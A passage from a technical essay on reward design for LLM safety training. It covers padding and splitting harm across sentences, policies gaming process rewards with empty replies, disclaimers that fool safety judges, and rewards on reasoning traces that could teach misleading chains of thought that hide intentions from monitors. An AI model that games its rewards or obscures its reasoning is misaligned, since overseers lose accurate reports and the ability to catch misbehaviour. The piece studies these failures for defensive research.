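Steps with lower scores get higher weights, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. In the nine-step solution, with $T = 1$, the planning steps now get −0.14, −0.19 and −0.23, so the model no longer gains reward by planning without solving. The first wrong step gets the largest penalty, −0.32.

How much padding lowers the penalty depends on the temperature. If we treat the harm scores of the ten-sentence answer as negative rewards and set $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, adding twenty harmless sentences lowers the total penalty only from 0.898 to 0.895. With $T = 1$, the same padding lowers it from 0.23 to 0.11, because the weights are then so even that the formula behaves much like a mean.

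With the minimum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Runs that used process scores matched the accuracy of a run rewarded for correct final answers in about 30% as many steps. This speed is the main attraction of local scores.

#### Spreading the harm out

When a response is scored by its most harmful sentence, or by its lowest-quality one, a model can reduce the penalty by splitting harmful content across several sentences. In the medicine answer, one sentence could recommend the first drug, another the second, and a third could suggest taking everything before bed. If each sentence gets a harm score of 0.4, a trainer who flags only sentences above 0.5 will flag none of them. Even without the threshold, the penalty drops from 0.9 to 0.4, although the answer is just as dangerous.

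One way to catch this is to treat the scores as independent probabilities and compute the chance that at least one sentence is harmful:

$$1 - \prod_{j} (1 - h_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the score of sentence $j$. This gives 0.94 for the original answer and 0.86 for the split version, so splitting gains the policy little. However, thirty harmless sentences at 0.05 come to 0.79, and the incentive to cut text is back. The better remedy is again to score the text so far, so that the guard reads all three sentences together. Whether policies learn to split harm during safety training is unknown, since no published experiment seems to have tested it.

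### Tying local scores to a verdict

Using the minimum delayed gaming in Cheng and colleagues' experiments but didn't prevent it. When process scores were the only reward, accuracy on the training problems fell sharply at step 270 while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. Their process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored a pleasant opening highly even though no solution followed. This happened in every run that relied on process scores alone.

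Fan and colleagues gave zero reward to any response without a recognisable final answer. This rule is easy to apply to multiple-choice questions, but many good answers to safety-related prompts have no fixed form. "Thank you" is a safe reply to any prompt, so a classifier that measures only harm would give it the highest score.

Cheng and colleagues' remedy was to add a reward for correct final answers on 800 of their 8,000 training problems. Training stayed stable, and the average score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 53.3%, compared with 48.3% when correct answers were the only reward. For process scores alone, the published average is 49.3%, but the five reported test scores average 48.3%. Almost all of the mixed reward's advantage comes from AMC23, a test with only about 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60.0%. The mixed reward also did better on the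 two other models they trained, by two to four points. All of these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect later collapses.

The mixture still failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process scores on Qwen2.5-7B. Training collapsed at step 365, four steps after the policy began to write long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Giving zero reward to responses that a detector flagged as repetitive helped little, because the policy produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

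This remedy would be much harder to use in safety training. The answer to a mathematics problem stays valid whatever the policy writes, so the same 800 answers can be used throughout the run, but a human safety verdict applies only to the response reviewed. PURE generated 512 responses per training step, so checking a tenth of them over 500 steps would take about 26,000 human reviews. In practice, another learned judge would have to serve as the anchor for most responses.

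#### When the anchor is also a model

The first exploit that Rahman and colleagues describe targeted the verdict on the whole solution. After attempting the given problem, the policy added a different one that it could already solve, and the reward model gave full marks based on the added problem. With the two reward models that checked individual steps, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. A third model, which gave only a verdict, was not exploited until about training step 400. Accuracy fell to almost zero in all three cases. Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit by allowing exactly one final answer and no text after it. A learned judge's verdict on a whole solution can therefore fail as completely as a badly combined set of local scores.

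#### How to combine the two

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, let the verdict control whether local quality counts at all. They trained models to choose the better of two answers and to write a critique explaining the choice. With $R$ equal to 1 if the critique matches a human one closely enough and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R & \text{if the choice is right} \end{cases}$$

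Even a good critique gets no reward if the choice is wrong. The reward also doesn't use recall, the share of the human's points that the critique mentions, to measure how well the two match, because recall tended to cause reward hacking. A model can get perfect recall by padding its critique until it mentions everything.

The safety equivalent would give 0 to any response that the judge labels unsafe and subtract local penalties only from safe ones. Padding could then not raise an unsafe answer's score above a safe one's. But a group of only unsafe answers would have no signal, and providing a signal for such groups is one of the best reasons to use local scores.

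Adding the two rewards together restores the training signal, but it also lets the model raise its reward by padding unsafe answers with harmless text. Suppose the trainer subtracts 100 points for an unsafe verdict and also subtracts the mean harm score. In a group of eight unsafe answers, four original and four padded, GRPO still gives the originals an advantage of −1 and the padded ones +1, because the 100-point penalty is the same for all eight. Difference rewards, or the worst sentence's score, would be safer additions than the mean.

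Training on several rewards can also favour the ones that are easier to earn. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that when a rule treats a primary and an auxiliary reward symmetrically, the best policy favours the auxiliary one if it is easier to earn. In the experiments of *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fixed weighted sums steered training towards the easier rewards, and average response length fell sharply. Neither paper is about safety training, but adding a safety score to a helpfulness score probably carries the same risk, because bland sentences are easier to write than useful ones.

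*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) gives a local reward to tokens that form a secure pattern and penalizes the whole program if it contains a vulnerability. The penalty is meant to catch structural errors that can't be seen in any single token. A policy might still earn extra local rewards by repeating secure patterns where the program doesn't need them.

#### Partial credit in coding

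More detailed scoring doesn't necessarily reduce gaming. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let the model redefine the function that runs the tests. The sparse reward gave a program full marks for passing every test and nothing otherwise, while the dense reward gave marks in proportion to the tests passed. They ran each version with ten random seeds.

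Reward hacking took hold slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the final rates were almost the same. Both rewards assign a single number to the whole response, so the experiment tests the effect of more detailed judging. It does not show whether rewards on individual tokens would have led to different results.

### Fooling the classifier

A policy can also disguise a harmful sentence as harmless rather than exploit the aggregation rule. For example, it might write that two medicines "go nicely together at bedtime" instead of recommending a combined dose. If the classifier gives this sentence a harm score of 0.05, the answer counts as safe under the mean, the sum and the maximum. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) notes more generally that limited or ambiguous reward signals may restrict what any aggregation function can achieve.

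A stock disclaimer can lower a harm score in two ways. Adding "Always ask your pharmacist" after dangerous advice lowers the mean of the sentence scores because the added sentence is harmless, but it doesn't change the maximum if the classifier reads each sentence alone. If the classifier reads the complete answer, the disclaimer may cause it to misjudge the whole answer as responsible.

A developer can usually tell the two kinds of gaming apart from the sentence scores of an answer that people judge harmful. If the dangerous sentence has a high score and the answer still earned a good reward, the policy exploited the rule. If all the scores are low, either the classifier missed the harm or the harm comes from several sentences combined.

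There is little direct evidence from safety training, and most of it concerns rewards for whole responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples from preference training in which the policy answered with stock apologies and excessive caution. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that must decide whether to answer a question about an image. The main kinds of hacking it lists are refusing harmless requests, inventing visual evidence and falling back on templates. Invented evidence is a particular problem for local scores, because a harm classifier may not flag any sentence in a refusal that cites a weapon not in the picture.

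*Jev-as-a-Reward* tested more directly for gaming of a safety judge. Adding a claim of safety, an opinion or an appeal to authority to a harmful response rarely changed the judge's verdict. The judge therefore seems to resist crude disclaimers, but the experimenters wrote these additions in advance, and a policy in training can try thousands of phrasings and keep the ones that work. When the experimenters replaced Jev with WildGuard as the source of reward, one of two runs showed a significant rise in harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed, according to one of the two models used to check.

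#### An independent evaluator

The usual precaution is to measure progress with a second judge that isn't used in the reward, but this helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, WildGuard also missed 16 and Llama-Guard-3 missed 15. If the errors were unrelated, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three. A newer version of Jev confidently missed 29 harmful responses in the same dataset, so an update from the same supplier is a poor choice for the second judge.

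Stronger models did no better on the hardest cases, ten responses from training that Jev had confidently passed and human annotators then labelled as harmful. None of the general language models that the experimenters tried as judges, including the most capable, flagged more than one of the ten, though some of the ten may be borderline.

Passing more responses to a second judge adds a lot of work. When the experimenters raised the confidence Jev needed to decide alone from 0.93 to 0.99, its confident misses fell from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then needed the second judge. With sentence scores, a trainer would have to decide whether to use the second judge for every sentence.

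## Safety rewards for reasoning traces

The trainer of a reasoning model has two texts to judge, the trace and the final answer, and one can be safe while the other is not. When a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, the model may work out a method in its trace and then refuse in its answer. It may also decide in the trace to refuse and then give the instructions anyway. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case a leak and the second an escape.

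Researchers collected traces and answers from 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each, and had two language models score both parts for twenty kinds of harm on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). In every model the traces scored worse on average than the answers, but the largest gap was only 0.028 points because most texts scored close to 1. The problem lies in a small number of serious cases, such as when a user asked GLM-Z1-9B about poisoning someone's food. The model considered doses and ways to avoid detection in its trace, then refused in its answer and suggested a crisis line.

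Reasoning can also make the answers themselves less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking off and on, using the same weights. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, though the second increase may be due to chance. The share of responses with harm in either the reasoning or the answer rose by 5 to 13 percentage points. Part of that rise comes from giving the judge a second text in which to find harm.

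A trace may also name a harm to reject it. "They might want to break in, so I shouldn't explain how the pins work" mentions burglary and lock mechanisms, but it is the reasoning a safety trainer wants. Such text is difficult for guard models to classify. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that guards such as LlamaGuard-4 lost up to 20 points of F1 on reasoning traces in earlier tests with the ReasoningShield dataset.

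### How harm develops in a trace

HarmThoughts is a set of 1,018 traces from four open reasoning models, with one of 16 labels on each of its 56,931 sentences. The labels describe what a sentence contributes to the reasoning and fall into six groups:

| Group | Typical sentence | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Overrides a refusal, or adds a warning and carries on | 2.9% |
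| Enabling compliance | Assumes that the user has a good motive, or adopts a persona | 2.1% |
| Executing harm | Plans the task, supplies knowledge or works around an obstacle | 60.5% |
| Concealing harm | Explains how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
| Preserving safety | Notes a risk, cites a rule or offers a safer alternative | 8.5% |
| Neutral | Considers the user's intent, weighs ethics or fills space | 22.6% |

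Kakkar and colleagues describe harm as developing in stages: the model suppresses a refusal, finds a reason to help, and then divides the task into steps. Their counts only partly support this. In 70% of the traces that contained an "executing harm" sentence, the five sentences before the first one contained no safety language, suppressed refusal or excuse for helping. A reward that penalised excuses would therefore have nothing to penalise just before the harm began in most of these traces, although an excuse may sometimes appear earlier.

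The dataset also can't show how dangerous an excuse is, because Kakkar and colleagues kept only traces that an earlier project had labelled harmful or partly harmful. To estimate how much "they are probably a locksmith" contributes to harm, a trainer would also need to know how often that sentence leads to a refusal.

A sentence's label can depend on what the model writes next. A warning that an activity is illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, and as "performative safety" if it then helps with the activity. As with the quoted slogan in the leaflet answer, a trainer who scores the sentence on its own can't know whether to reward or penalise it.

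Detectors separate harmful from harmless sentences fairly well but have trouble assigning the 16 labels. Linear classifiers that read the models' internal activations reached a macro F1 above 0.85 on the two-way distinction and between 0.46 and 0.50 on all 16 labels. The best general language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with examples in its prompt, reached 0.56 on the 16 labels. A small Llama model that Kakkar and colleagues trained on the dataset reached 0.64 and chose the right label for 77% of sentences.

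These scores mostly measure agreement with another language model. Eight people labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces, with good agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset. Claude saw the whole trace, while the detectors classified each sentence independently, so some of their errors were unavoidable. A trainer could use such a detector now to tell whether a sentence is harmful, but using it to penalise excuses and instructions differently would be much riskier.

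### Four ways to reward two parts

Let $S_{\text{tr}}$ and $S_{\text{ans}}$ be safety scores from 0 to 1 for the trace and the answer. The simplest reward ignores the trace:

$$R = S_{\text{ans}}$$

A stricter rule, which the Qwen Team used with its guard, gives a reward only if both parts are safe. With scores of 0 or 1, this is a product:

$$R = S_{\text{tr}}\, S_{\text{ans}}$$

Latif and colleagues use a weighted sum instead:

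$$R = 0.75\, S_{\text{ans}} + 0.25\, S_{\text{tr}}$$

The judge grades the harm in each part from 1 to 5, and the formula converts a grade $g$ into a safety score of $(5-g)/4$. A response without a final answer gets 0, so the model can't earn a reward by reasoning until it reaches the length limit. For benign prompts, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is.

The fourth design is safety-aware reasoning alignment, or SARA, which Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. It adds a bonus for recognising a harmful request early:

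$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, S_{\text{tr}} \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, S_{\text{ans}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the number that come before the first "safety-aware" sentence. A sentence counts as safety-aware only if it identifies the harmful intent and gives it as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. If the trace contains no such sentence, $k$ equals $N$ and the trace's reward is zero. For benign prompts, SARA rewards the answer for not refusing and does not score the trace.

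The table shows how the four rules score five responses to the lock question, with every part either fully safe or fully unsafe:

| Trace | Answer | Answer only | Both safe | Weighted sum | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to refuse in the first sentence | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, decides to refuse in the ninth of ten sentences | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Works out the method | Refuses | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
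| Decides to refuse in the first sentence | Gives instructions | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Works out the method | Gives instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SARA gives the same score to a refusal after a harmful trace and a harmful answer after a clean trace, which seems wrong if users see only the answer. The weighted sum scores the refusal three times as high, but it still lets a clean trace offset some harm in the answer. For example, an answer with a harm grade of 2 after a clean trace earns 0.81, more than a complete refusal after a harmful trace.

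SARA's bonus also has a loophole similar to step inflation. If the model writes four sentences before recognizing the user's intent, the bonus is 0.6 in a trace of ten sentences and 0.9 in a trace of forty, so the model can raise its reward by writing more afterwards. Multiplying the bonus by $S_{\text{tr}}$ keeps the reward low when a model opens with a stock refusal and then plans the break-in anyway, because the trace as a whole gets a low score. The drawback is that a harmless trace that never mentions the user's intent gets no reward for its reasoning.

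### One number for the whole response

SARA and the weighted sum both evaluate the two parts separately, then combine the results into one number for the whole response. SARA uses the objective from *DAPO*, in which every token of a response gets the same advantage. Latif and colleagues' main method uses evolution strategies, which don't assign credit to tokens. It adds random noise to the model's weights to make 30 variants, scores each variant on the training prompts, and moves the weights towards the variants that did well.

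What a single number does to a leak is easiest to see in GRPO. Take a group of four responses, one for each combination of safe and unsafe parts, with the scores from the table above. The advantages are:

| Trace and answer | Answer only | Both safe | Weighted sum | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.26 | +1.41 |
| Unsafe, safe (leak) | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.63 | 0 |
| Safe, unsafe (escape) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.63 | 0 |
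| Unsafe, unsafe | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.26 | −1.41 |

The ideal update for the leak would discourage the harmful reasoning and encourage the refusal. The weighted sum encourages both, the joint rule discourages both, and SARA leaves both alone. These errors partly cancel across the group, as they do with other broadcast rewards. Neither study tried placing the trace's reward on the trace's last token and the answer's reward on the answer's last token, which could avoid some of the errors. With reward-to-go, the refusal would then get credit only for its own safety, while the trace would get credit for both parts because it influences the answer.

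The trace score also influences training more than its 0.25 weight suggests. When every response in a GRPO group ends in a refusal, only the trace scores differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels their weight. As the model learns to refuse, more groups consist entirely of refusals, so the trace scores increasingly determine the update. Under an answer-only reward, these groups would produce no update.

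An answer-only reward still trains the reasoning trace, even though the judge sees only the answer. When the reward is broadcast to every token, the trace usually gets most of the update because it contains most of the tokens.

### What SARA changed

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues measure the share of responses in which the trace and the answer have opposite safety labels. They call this the deceptive safety alignment rate, although a mismatch can't show an intention to deceive. A trace counts as safe if a guard passes it as a whole or if it contains at least one safety-aware sentence.

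This definition misses some of the worst cases. A trace that works through poisoning methods and then decides to refuse contains a safety-aware sentence, so a refusal after it would count as a match, while Li, Hou and colleagues would call the same response a leak. The mismatch rate can also rise when a model's answers become safer. SafePath, an earlier method that trains on examples of safe reasoning, raised the share of safe answers in a 14-billion-parameter model from 53.7% to 61.7% on one test, but the mismatch rate rose from 25.6% to 38.0% because the traces hardly improved.

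Before extra training, mismatch rates on StrongREJECT ranged from 0% for GPT-oss-20B to 26.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Forcing Gemma4-8B to start its trace with harmful text raised its rate from 5.8% to 37.4%. In that test, 2.6% of Gemma's answers were unsafe, so at least 34.8% of its responses had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer.

For the training experiment, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues used two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model. The training set had 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and half began with a misleading forced opening. They compared SARA with RECAP, which uses the same kind of forced openings but rewards only the answer. The table gives mismatch rates, where lower is better.

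| Model and test | Before training | Answer-only reward (RECAP) | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, forced opening | 33.2% | 29.1% | 14.7% |
| 8B, ordinary harmful prompts | 15.0% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 14B, forced opening | 25.6% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| 14B, ordinary harmful prompts | 20.2% | 4.2% | 5.4% |

On ordinary prompts, rewarding only the answer removed about three quarters of the mismatches, as many as SARA did. It also raised the share of traces with a safety-aware sentence from 56.6% to 71.0% on the 8B model, compared with 72.8% for SARA. One would expect this if the reward for the answer also trains the trace. SARA did better than answer-only rewards when an attacker wrote the start of the trace, but its answers in that test were slightly less safe than RECAP's, at 97.4% against 99.4% on the 8B model and 95.9% against 99.0% on the 14B model.

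SARA's safer traces gave it little advantage over RECAP against H-CoT, an attack that was not used in training either method. H-CoT manipulates a model's reasoning, so SARA ought to have done better. The 8B model gave safe answers to 52% of these attacks after SARA and 50% after RECAP, up from 16%. The 14B model reached 56% with both.

#### What the early-recognition bonus adds

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues also trained the 8B model with each component of the reward by itself. With forced openings, they got these results:

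| Reward | Traces with a safety-aware sentence | Safe answers | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% |
| Trace safety | 64.2% | 99.4% | 15.6% |
| Early recognition | 71.6% | 93.3% | 18.5% |
| All three (SARA) | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% |

Training with only a plain safety score for the trace, and no reward for the answer, achieved nearly all of the reduction in mismatches and kept the answers as safe as answer-only training did. Compared with this, the full reward mainly added sentences that recognise the harm. The same language model identified those sentences for the reward and counted them in the test, so some of the gain may come from learning phrasing that this model classifies as recognising harm.

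Recognizing harm also doesn't guarantee refusal. When training rewarded only early recognition, 12.6% of the answers to ordinary harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 1.2% under the answer-only reward. The model presumably learned to write that a request was harmful without always refusing it.

SARA's effect on over-refusal is harder to explain because SARA never scores traces for benign prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, the 8B model's helpfulness score was 91.2% with SARA and 67.0% with RECAP. The 14B model scored slightly higher with RECAP (99.6%) than with SARA (96.8%).

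Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues argue that answer-only rewards cause models to recognise harm mainly at the answer stage. As evidence, they show that internal activations separate harmful from benign prompts more clearly at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning trace. A simpler explanation is that the model can draw on its own reasoning by the time it begins the answer. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

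### What the weighted reward achieved

Latif and colleagues tested their reward on VibeThinker-3B, a small model that other developers had trained heavily for reasoning. They used only 30 prompts, half harmful and half benign. In training, each prompt came with an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They removed this instruction for testing. It helps with uniformly unsafe groups because it makes the model produce some safe responses to learn from.

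They ran the same reward with three training methods. "Anchoring" pulls the weights back towards their starting values after each step.

| Training | Unsafe complete responses | Unsafe answers | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 16.6% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | 14.9% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with anchoring | 9.9% | 10.4% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 16.4% | 88.0% |

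Only the anchored version clearly improved safety. The other two differences in the first column are small enough to be due to chance, so the reward alone can't explain the improvement. GRPO's failure is also weak evidence, because that run used 1,000 prompts and 19,200 generated responses, while the evolution strategies used 30 prompts and 90,000 responses. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that these differences prevent a fair comparison.

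The experiment also provides little evidence about the choice of 0.75 and 0.25. Latif and colleagues call it a simple way to emphasise the answer, and their main comparison has no run with different weights or with an answer-only reward. It also doesn't report how often the traces alone were unsafe. The unsafe rate for complete responses comes from a judge that read the trace and answer together. That rate was slightly lower than the rate for answers alone, so it doesn't count every response with harm in either part.

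The paper lists further limitations. Each method had one training run, and the 200 test prompts had already been used to check earlier exploratory runs. Claude Opus 4.8 supplied both the training reward and the main test results. No test checked whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

### Choosing between traces

Preference training, such as DPO, offers another way to treat the two parts differently. Let $m_{\text{tr}}$ measure how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred trace, minus the same change for the rejected trace, and let $m_{\text{ans}}$ be the equivalent for the answers. Ordinary DPO minimises

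$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\text{tr}} + m_{\text{ans}})\big)$$

so it gives both parts the same weight. Latif and colleagues mention a method called Alignment-Weighted DPO, which assigns different weights to reasoning traces and final answers. In its simplest form, such a loss would be

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_{\text{tr}}\, m_{\text{tr}} + w_{\text{ans}}\, m_{\text{ans}})\big)$$

Here the weights directly scale the updates to each part's tokens, whereas in SARA the equal weights on the trace and answer only affect the size of a single number that all tokens share.

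A trainer can also create the preferred trace by correcting the rejected one. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, IPO, that intervenes in reasoning traces and uses the corrections for preference learning. Suppose a trace about the lock starts planning the break-in at its fourth sentence, and the corrected version replaces that sentence with a decision to refuse. If the first three sentences are identical, their log-probabilities cancel exactly in $m_{\text{tr}}$. The update then applies only to the text from the fourth sentence onward, even though nobody scored individual tokens. That text still shares one preference label, so harmless sentences after the fourth in the rejected trace are penalized too.

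Latif and colleagues summarise STAIR as combining structured safety reasoning with tree search and repeated preference training. Tree search explores several continuations from the same point. These branches share all the text before that point, so they could provide pairs of this kind without anyone writing a correction.

#### How much safety reasoning is enough

In RAPO, Wei and colleagues first teach the model to begin its trace with a separate paragraph about safety, then train it with GRPO. The method doesn't train on preference pairs, although its name includes "preference". A language model judges whether the safety paragraph is detailed enough for the request, with deductions for excessive length, and the final answer is separately judged +1 or −1. The reward is the sum of the two scores, so it is again one number for the whole response.

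The design follows from measurements on Qwen3-1.7B. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, safety-related text made up 36.8% of the trace when the model refused and 17.6% when it complied. For the most complicated attacks in a second dataset, the shares were 24.8% and 6.4%. Wei and colleagues conclude that harder attacks require more safety reasoning, and prove a similar result in a simplified mathematical model. But the measurements would look much the same if the model wrote more about safety because it was already going to refuse.

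Training still reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against a DeepSeek model from 68.7% to 5.6%. The rest of the trace gets no safety score of its own, because splitting and judging every sentence would take too much computation during reinforcement learning. A model could therefore write a careful first paragraph and still leak harmful details later in the trace, as long as its final answer is a refusal.

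### Should the trace affect the reward at all?

The main objection to all these designs is that developers also use traces to catch misbehaviour. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a model that intends to cheat. A monitor can detect this intention more easily if the model writes it in its trace. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

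Penalizing statements in a chain-of-thought (CoT) trace can remove them without changing the model's behaviour. OpenAI therefore aims to keep traces away from the automated graders that supply rewards in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes such grading as one of the clearest threats to monitoring, because models may learn to write misleading traces.

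The policy is difficult to follow in practice. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that graders accidentally had access to the traces in some training of recent OpenAI models. Anthropic made the same mistake with several Claude models, in about 8% of training episodes. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the accidents had not damaged monitoring. This is somewhat reassuring about accidents, but it is little evidence about a reward like SARA's, which deliberately bases half the score on the trace.

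SARA's bonus makes reasoning traces less reliable for monitoring. Without the bonus, a sentence such as "this user wants to break in, so I should refuse" is some evidence that the model has recognised the danger. A monitor should trust that sentence less once training rewards the model for writing it. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues mention earlier findings that traces can become obfuscated under training pressure, but their own metrics depend on the text of the trace, so they can't be used to tell whether this happened.

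#### When the trace is part of the output

However, some traces reach the user. Latif and colleagues point out that companies usually hide the trace when they offer a model through an online service, but an open model's trace is part of the visible output. Instructions for opening a lock are just as useful in a trace as in an answer. Li, Hou and colleagues add that a refusal in the answer no longer contains the risk if the trace is visible, logged or passed to other software.

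Both arguments are sound, and the right choice depends on how people will use the model. The case for leaving the trace out of the reward is strongest for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, hides its reasoning from users and carries out tasks with software tools. Harmful text in such a model's trace never reaches the user, and a misleading trace could hide a harmful action from the monitor.

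For an open chat model, however, I think rewarding the trace is reasonable. After release, the developer can't hide, filter or monitor the traces, and an attacker can write the beginning of a trace, which is where SARA helped most. The drawback is that rewarding traces could make them less honest, and the developer may want to read honest traces when testing the model before release.

A company that shows traces to users but controls the service can leave the trace ungraded during training and use a separate filter to remove harmful passages from the displayed version. Monitors can still read the original.

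The difficult case is an open model that other companies will use as an agent, because users can read its traces and those companies may depend on the same traces to supervise it. A developer might compromise by penalising only usable instructions, not statements about intentions. In HarmThoughts, 64% of sentences carry out or conceal the harm, while only 5% disable safety or justify helping, so this penalty could cover most of the dangerous text and spare most of the warning signs. However, even the best detector often confuses the individual labels, and penalising instructions might still teach the model to write less about its plans.
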